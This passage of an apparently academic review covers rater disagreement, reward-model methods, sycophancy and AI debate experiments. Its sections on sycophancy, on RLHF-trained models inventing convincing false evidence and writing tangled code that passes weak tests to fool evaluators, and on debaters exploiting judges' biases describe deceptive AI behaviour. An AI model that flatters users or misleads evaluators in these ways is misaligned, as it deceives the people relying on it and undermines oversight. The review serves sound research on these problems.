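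They also respond to several objections, including that better statistical models could account for the noise, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, reword the question behind a constructed preference, fix the task that produced an artifact and keep a genuine preference. They add that the errors are not random, because they lean towards leniency. The first point is persuasive if one can tell the four kinds apart, which requires more data than most collections contain. The second is weaker because it relies on the ratio.

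Another objection is that raters were not paying attention, but this is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency. The researchers answer that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. Still, people who are attentive for most of a session can lose focus when they reach the sixth greeting, and several of the printed examples look like such lapses.

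They use an example budget to answer the objection that checking is too expensive. In a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. The repeats would have to be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier scores. A developer would then know how many repeats matched as well as how many did not, which cannot be determined from PRISM or PluriHarms.

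### Majorities and second thoughts

Even a complete set of repeated ratings could not expose a mistake that raters share and repeat, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds. To measure reliability, developers need correct answers from a source other than the ratings. An engineer could say how dangerous the information in the reactor requests is, but there is no agreed authority on questions such as whether abortion is wrong, which several PRISM participants asked about.

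The records also contain first reactions. PRISM participants worked alone and spent about 70 minutes in total on a survey and their conversations. Kirk and colleagues note that people might reach different conclusions after discussing the questions together. They also warn that a preference can work against the person who holds it, as when someone wants an AI model to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful.

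Asking raters the same question again can't show what they would think after reflection, and it may make those who do reflect look inconsistent. If a rater scores an answer at 80, learns that its central claim is false and later scores it at 30, the measure that Ghafouri and colleagues use counts the 50-point gap as inconsistency. It counts a rater who never learns of the error and gives the answer 80 both times as consistent.

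## Training experiments with contested or unreliable ratings

Rating records show how much raters differ, but not how their differences affect a model. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times and changing only who supplies the ratings or how the training method handles disagreement.

### Five treatments of the same ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany and asked each to rate five AI answers to prompts about gender. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety training, sometimes instructing it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants indicated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that an answer was toxic, meaning rude, threatening or insulting to a group. They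 also rated its helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed 85% of the time, including when one person chose "agree" and another "strongly agree".

The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, treating the toxicity ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

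| Treatment of the ratings | Data left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 ratings | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | One rating per answer | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | One rating per answer | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | One rating per answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | About 260 answers | −0.039 |

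Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. But it also left about three times as much data as majority voting. The last treatment did worst, although it kept only about 15% of the answers, so its result may be weak evidence about consensus. Averaging is the more informative comparison because it also hides disagreement (ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3), yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

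Majority voting may have done badly because three raters on a five-point scale often have no majority. If they choose 2, 4 and 5, the "majority" rating is picked at random, which would explain why this treatment barely beat using the first rater. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting in small panels than for preserving disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a related problem in hate-speech detection, where training on majority labels seemed to make a model overconfident about the posts that divided raters. The paper hypothesizes that the same problem extends to reward models.

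The choice of scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point scale, and the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

The raters' demographic group had an even smaller effect. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 0.046. People also disagreed widely within each group, so no group had a single view for the model to learn.

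### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Many remedies for disagreement start from a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each question has one correct label and estimates both the labels and each rater's accuracy. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) contrasts it with more recent work that tries to predict the spread of opinion.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the older idea to language models. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that every pair of answers has a "latent true preference", which may be a tie. It works as follows:

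1. Estimate the true preference for each pair from the raters' votes.
2. Estimate how often each rater votes for A, for B or for a tie when the true preference is each of these.
3. Use these estimates to revise the true preferences, and repeat until the numbers settle.
4. Discard the estimated ties and train on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

The training objective multiplies each pair's usual loss by

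½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

where H measures how evenly the reliability-weighted votes divide, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. With five equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 ratings. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref, RGPO raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3% on an automated benchmark that corrects for response length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on a harder one. The stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained up to 7 points on the first benchmark but did slightly worse on the second with two of the three training methods. RGPO also classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally.

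HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first rating of an answer as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these constructed raters. But RGPO's gains on this dataset may come more from discarding pairs on which raters disagreed than from identifying reliable raters.

RGPO treats disagreement mainly as error, so it can override a consistent minority. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer short answers and three always prefer detailed ones. Leaving ties aside, the method can fit these votes perfectly by treating the short answer as always better and the three raters as always wrong. Their estimated reliability falls to zero, and the 7–3 split then counts as unanimous. Because the minority was consistent, the pair's weight rises from 0.56 to 0.88, which trains the model more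 strongly toward the majority's taste.

The minority's votes can count against them. If a rater always chooses the "wrong" answer, step 3 treats their vote for B as evidence for A. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this explicitly by giving each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, the rater's choice counts fully. At 0.5 it has no effect, and below 0.5 it counts as a vote for the other answer. This reversal makes sense if the rater confused the two buttons, but not if they wanted a detailed answer.

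Huang and colleagues say that the latent preference is a statistical summary and need not be an objectively correct answer. But the training moves the model towards that preference, and they report average win rates on their benchmarks, which wouldn't show whether a minority was worse off.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In a common version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

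Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developers fit both numbers to the recorded choices. An answer that everyone finds mediocre can then have the same average as one that half the raters love and half dislike, but a smaller spread.

Comparisons alone can't determine these averages and spreads. For example, multiplying them all by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad", which other AI models supply.

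A single average and spread also can't represent two opposed camps with nobody in between. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each point on a rating scale its own probability, so the distribution can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2 and finds that the predictions more often have several peaks where raters disagree more.

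Distributional models treat disagreement as information, which is a mistake if the disagreement comes from carelessness. For example, some PRISM participants gave erratic scores to greetings, and a distributional model could represent those scores as a real division of opinion. Developers must then decide how to use the distribution. If they train the language model on the average score, they discard the spread again. If they penalize answers with a wide spread, a few careless ratings can make a good answer look controversial.

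Reward models are also harder to evaluate where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward-model scores track human ratings less closely on answers with high disagreement. Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect model, because divisive answers tend to have similar average ratings, near the middle of the scale.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group of raters and train the language model to raise the lowest group's score. Nobody has to say in advance who belongs to which group. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. It then finds the group with the lowest average reward, adjusts the language model to please that group, and checks again which group is lowest. The objective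 is to maximize

min over groups u of (average reward for group u) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty.

In one experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences did not conflict, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups.

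The larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters with different preferences. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. After RLHF with this reward model, the smaller group preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 45% of the time. With MaxMin-RLHF instead, it did so 60% of the time, and the larger group also preferred the trained model's answers slightly more often.

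That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering two groups of equal size, and RLHF on equal groups already gave the second group a win rate of 52%. On the other two sets of preferences, the corresponding gains were only two and three points. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The objective also requires comparing scores between groups, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't support. Adding 100 to every score in group A wouldn't change the choices the model predicts for that group, but it would make group B look worse off, so training would serve only group B. Developers need some other way to put the groups on a common scale.

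MaxMin-RLHF treats differences between groups as information and differences within a group as noise. If the people in one group share a false belief about medicine, the method protects that belief as it would a minority's values. Even when the groups are real, MaxMin-RLHF produces one model for everyone. Chua and colleagues warn that methods designed for diversity can still discard acceptable alternatives if they end up choosing a single target.

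### Reward models for individuals

Personalized reward models go further and estimate each rater's own preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a small set of shared scoring functions, V₁ to V_K, and gives rater n a personal mixture of them:

r_n(answer) = w_n1 V₁(answer) + … + w_nK V_K(answer)

The weights are never negative and add up to one. If V₁ favours short answers and V₂ detailed ones, a rater might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Training adjusts the functions and the weights together to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible. Because raters share the functions, the method needs less data per rater than fitting a separate reward model for each one would.

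In PluriHarms, raters' own earlier scores predicted their other scores better than the group's averages did. This is some evidence that individual records help predict ratings, but it doesn't show that training on those records produces a model people like better.

A personalized reward model treats a rater's consistent choices as preferences, so it also learns the rater's consistent mistakes. If someone consistently rewards agreement, their reward model will favour agreement, even when they are wrong and would rather be told.

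### Ratings that reward flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). They also found that, in comparisons Anthropic had collected for RLHF, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

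Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias in the ratings can grow during training. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(t × r)

where r is the answer's reward and t is the strength of the training. Suppose that 55 of 100 raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The Bradley–Terry model then scores agreement about 0.2 higher. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, training with t = 1 raises this to 34%, and t = 5 raises it to 54%.

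A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would agree just 2.7% of the time at t = 5, so the effect is largest when the starting model is neither very likely nor very unlikely to agree. Strong training can also increase sycophancy even when agreement earns a lower reward on average, if a few sycophantic answers score extremely well.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers (0.2 in the example) to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Developers would still have to identify the prompts that contain a false belief, or the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

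*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) later questioned how much of the sycophancy in actual models comes from human preferences. It applied three sycophancy tests at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Sycophancy was already well established after the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers, and preference training often changed it little or not at all. If that holds generally, changing the preference comparisons alone won't fix sycophancy.

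*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of comparisons between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Raters may reward flattery on some topics and under some instructions, but they do not seem to do so everywhere.

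Some of the conflicting results also come from how sycophancy is measured. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after a user objects, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this count depends on both how hard the objection pushes the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose an objection lowers the log-odds of an answer by 1 in two models. The model that was 60% confident falls to 36% and changes its answer, while the one that was 90% confident falls to 77% and keeps it. The later stages of training mostly change how firmly the model holds its answer, so they can alter the test result without changing how much the model responds to pressure.

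Sycophancy in preference data can come from the AI model that generates the data as well as from human approval. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that it can spread this way even when the material has nothing to do with agreement. The researchers used 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly, and measured how often a model gave in when a user said it was wrong.

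As of late 2026, the evidence supports the claim that preference training can amplify sycophancy if the reward model scores agreement higher and the starting model has no strong tendency either way. This is narrower than the claim often drawn from the 2023 work. Preference training isn't the main origin of sycophancy in every model, and whether it makes a particular model more sycophantic depends on the data.

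### Wrong answers that persuade raters

Training on approval could also teach a model to hide its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, then recruited people to judge whether the answers were correct. Thirty-five people judged answers to the reading questions, with the passage available and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

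| | People's approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they learned to write tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed simple tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models misled people far less.

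In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the set-up caused much of this effect. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the text the model received. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded plausible. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

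Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it hadn't improved in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why the reward originally rose at the expense of accuracy.

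The critics repeated one of the three settings but not the study with people. Wen and colleagues' human results still show that a model can become more persuasive when its reward doesn't depend on the facts, and that this persuasiveness carries over to people who have the facts but little time. The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where both the language model and the reward model usually have the relevant text. The programming result also comes from an unusual reward, given when a program passed its two easiest tests.

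Commercial systems provide some further evidence. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that a 2025 regression in its models' behaviour came from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that such problems have occurred, but they distinguish between ordinary users' feedback and that of paid raters. A user who asks for praise and then rates the answer has a different motive from a rater instructed to check it.

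### Choosing whose ratings to use

Experiments that change one thing at a time can establish cause and effect for the models they train. In Ali and colleagues' study, replacing men's ratings with women's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. But men and women had disagreed about which answers were toxic, and the study used GPT-4o-mini to score toxicity. A scorer closer to the men's view might have judged some of the same change to be excessive caution.

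A developer may also adopt RGPO to get the best estimate of a shared preference, or MaxMin-RLHF to give priority to the worst-served group. Training experiments can show whether each method achieves its aim and how much worse off it leaves everyone else. They can't determine whether a group's dissatisfaction should outweigh the preferences of a larger group, because combining the two into a score requires deciding beforehand how much weight each should get.

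## Experiments on whether debate makes human judges more accurate

The theorems on debate depend on assumptions about how well people judge. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people judge in practice by having them decide debates about questions with known answers. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The plots are invented, so a judge who hasn't read the story can rarely guess the answer.

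### Short debates with the story in view

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. The writers produced two arguments for each question, one for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and included one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

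The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each of about 1,470 questions in each condition.

The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was also the one careful readers found the most plausible alternative. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if the argument for it was longer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start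 or after finding them misleading.

The two sides had written their arguments independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, allowed up to five minutes per judgement and let judges abstain. After the second round, judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2%.

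The researchers then rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Under these rules, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges read the counter-arguments. But the share also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw only the new quotations, so the counter-arguments added very little. The experiment had so few judges that it could have missed a modest benefit, though most of the differences were in the opposite direction.

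### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several parts of the experiment at once. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. These passages made up 3.5% of the story on average. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

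Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert defended an answer chosen at random. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over time.

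The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. Each judge reported a probability for each answer and received a score of

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they did only slightly better than this baseline in debates and worse in consultancies. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and putting 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3 even before the penalty for continuing. When judges of debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

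Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each condition, and some verdicts could have several causes. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could reply. The most common problem in consultancy, found in 52% of the wrong verdicts, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

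The researchers expect more skilled debaters to reduce errors in debate and more skilled consultants to increase errors in consultancy. The expectation about debate is plausible for honest debaters who overlook evidence, but dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

These results don't contradict the earlier null results, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to quotations chosen by both sides made judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges were more accurate with two advocates than with one, and had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Debate could therefore be better than a single advocate but no better than a good selection of evidence.

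### Stronger AI debaters

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a debater and found no benefit from debate. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was poor at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) soon reported a different result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. The debaters argued for three rounds about a story that the judge could not see, and software again verified their quotations.

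| Who argued | Judges right in debate | Judges right in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Human judges were right in 88% of Khan and colleagues' debates and 78% of their consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The main test collected 953 judgements on only 47 questions, so it is better evidence about these judges than about how well the method would work on other questions.

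The experiment also helps explain why the earlier studies differed. Michael and colleagues had suggested that their judges benefited from asking questions and from debates with no fixed length. But Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or just read a finished transcript, and all the debates had three rounds. Neither feature seems essential, so the more likely explanations are the hidden story, the debaters' skill and the choice of baseline. An additional test with an AI judge supports the baseline explanation, because that judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

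Most of the remaining errors in debate happened because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Judges were somewhat underconfident, unlike the most confident judges in the 2023 study. In debates without questions, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to trust, as long as judges remained this well calibrated on other subjects.

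Higher accuracy also makes judges agree more often. Two judges who are each right 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will give the same answer 66% of the time. At 88%, they will do so 79% of the time. They agree more because there is a right answer and each is more likely to find it. The judges were also already unusually likely to agree, because Khan and colleagues had narrowed a group of 30 to 21 partly by how often each person agreed with the others.

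### Judges who begin with opposing beliefs

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had strong views about the subject, unlike most people asked about the plot of a story they haven't read. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones from 650 candidates in the US. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against scientific articles.

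The AI model GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and one randomly chosen side in the consultancies. The researchers gave it reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The judges recorded a verdict and a confidence level before and after each round. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%, so final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate. The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, added claims about climate change and reported an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so debate helped less with climate claims.

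On COVID-19, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures compare debate with consultancy, so they do not show that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much. The results are different when measured against judges' own starting points. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of all sessions in which a judge changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

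| Group and method | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 46 of 76 cases (61%) and sceptics in 25 of 64 (39%). Sceptics don't seem to have simply distrusted the AI, since they changed their minds almost as often as mainstream judges when a consultant correctly told them they were wrong (72% compared with 78%). The study doesn't explain why mainstream judges were easier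 to mislead.

Debate also did not bring the groups closer in accuracy. Sceptics were 2.2 points behind before the debates and 2.1 points behind afterwards. The gap was small to begin with because people's general outlook poorly predicted how well they judged particular claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks work less well. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate, unlike consultancy, equalizes performance between the groups, but their statistical test of this was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

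Two groups can also be equally accurate while giving different answers. If the groups' mistakes were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a sceptic would agree on about 53% of claims before a debate and 58% afterwards. If they tended to make opposite mistakes, they would agree less often. Finding out whether debate reduced the division would require comparing the two groups' verdicts on the same claims, because their accuracy scores do not show how often they agreed.

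Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who started with the right answer. They abandoned it in 43 of 283 debates (15%) and 85 of 275 consultancies (31%). Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, since judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 74 of 165 debates (45%) and 79 of 173 consultancies (46%). Compared with judges' starting answers, however, debate corrected more mistakes than it caused in both groups.

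Debate corrected a smaller share of judges' mistakes when the judges had been more confident: 61.5% of low-confidence mistakes, 50.0% of moderate-confidence mistakes and 33.3% of high-confidence mistakes. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence mistakes, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, but still not well calibrated. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

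The gain from debate was 31 more correct verdicts in 448 sessions, and some of it may have come simply from judges seeing evidence. As in the 2023 study, no group of judges only read the sources. Quotations alone helped the workers in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, so a neutral summary of the evidence might have helped these judges as much as a debate did.

### Less knowledge or less ability

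Researchers can't grade verdicts on questions that nobody can answer. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains how a method called *sandwiching* avoids this problem. Researchers find people who know less than the available experts and test whether debate brings their judgements up to the experts' level. Hiding a story from the judges is an easy way to set this up, because anyone who hasn't read the story is a non-expert on it.

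This setup reproduces a gap in knowledge but not in ability. Once a debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge can understand it as well as the debater does. But quoting every line of an advanced proof may not help a judge who can't follow it. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both acknowledge that their experiments cover only differences in access to information.

The OpenAI physics debates of 2019 came closer to testing a gap in ability between debaters and judges, and they ran into obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find these to be a significant problem in debates about stories. One likely reason is that many disputes about a story can be settled by quoting a sentence that software can confirm is in the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge would have no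 way to tell.

Some expert knowledge can't be supported by quoting a sentence. A radiologist with experience of thousands of scans may recognise a tumour without being able to explain exactly how. Michael and colleagues list such knowledge as an open problem for debate. In his talk, Michael adds that researchers at Google DeepMind got no positive results on questions with no hidden text, although their judge was a weaker AI model rather than a person.

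### Questions with an answer key

Every task in these experiments also had an answer key. For the stories, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues avoided disputed questions by using only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even so, in 13% of their ratings, debaters in the 2023 study considered the official answer arguable at best. Judges in such cases had to work out what the question's author had probably meant. Someone using an AI system for advice has no such author, and Michael and colleagues note that the right reading of an ambiguous question would then depend on the user's situation, values and goals.

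The COVID-19 claims divided people, but they were claims of fact. Judges had to decide how well masks work, not whether a city should have made them compulsory. These studies therefore measure reliability and provide no evidence about whether debate makes people with different values more likely to agree.

Michael argues in his talk that people could not solve this problem by asking a truthful AI system what they ought to do. Debaters need to know what someone values to tell which arguments are relevant, and people value different things, so he concludes that no single debater could serve everyone. People can also be wrong about what they want, and researchers have no set of correct answers about what someone would want after careful reflection.

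## Experiments on judges' biases and on combining several judges

Judges can be accurate on average and still have a weakness that trained debaters would exploit. Three recent studies examine the mistakes people make when supervising AI systems, and one also tests whether several judges do better than one.

### Styles of argument that sway judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one written debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges did not see the story, only three turns from each debater (an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal). They earned a bonus for picking the debater that accused the culprit.

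In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a particular bias. The researchers assigned each style equally often to the side accusing the culprit and to the other side, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

| Bias | What the altered side did | Shift toward that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, or relying too much on what one hears first | Kept returning to the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
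| Overlooking fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Trust in jargon | Used legal or forensic language that added no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for length | Used more words and detail than it needed | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Verdicts moved toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points overall. Only about 75 people judged each style, so none of the four effects is statistically significant alone, and the data can't show whether one style works better than another. The wordy side also gave an extra supporting reason, which a judge could reasonably have counted in its favour.

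The average combines different results for the first and second speakers. When neither side's style was altered, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. Altering the first speaker's style did not raise its share, which was then 67%. Altering the second speaker's style lowered the first speaker's share to 50%. The 8.6-point figure is half the gap between 67% and 50%. The evidence that these styles win votes therefore comes almost entirely from the second speaker. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the difference between the two speakers may be partly chance.

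Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tried the altered debates on six AI models. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict toward the altered side and moved none away from it. The result therefore applies to texts selected for persuasiveness, and an ordinary wordy argument might have less effect. But training a debater to persuade an AI judge would involve far more selection of the same kind.

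The experiment also left out the main protection that debate is supposed to offer, an opponent's objections. The other side's words stayed the same as in the unaltered debate, so it never pointed out a false choice or a meaningless technical term, as an opponent trained to win would have reason to do. Liu and colleagues found that style can sway a judge when nobody objects to it, but they did not test how much of the effect would remain after an objection.

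Judges also did little better than chance (50%), identifying the culprit's accuser in 51% of the unaltered debates and 52% of the altered ones. Accuracy stayed about the same because the researchers helped the right side as often as the wrong one. But style can matter more when the arguments leave a judge this uncertain than when one side is clearly winning.

### Noticing the manipulation

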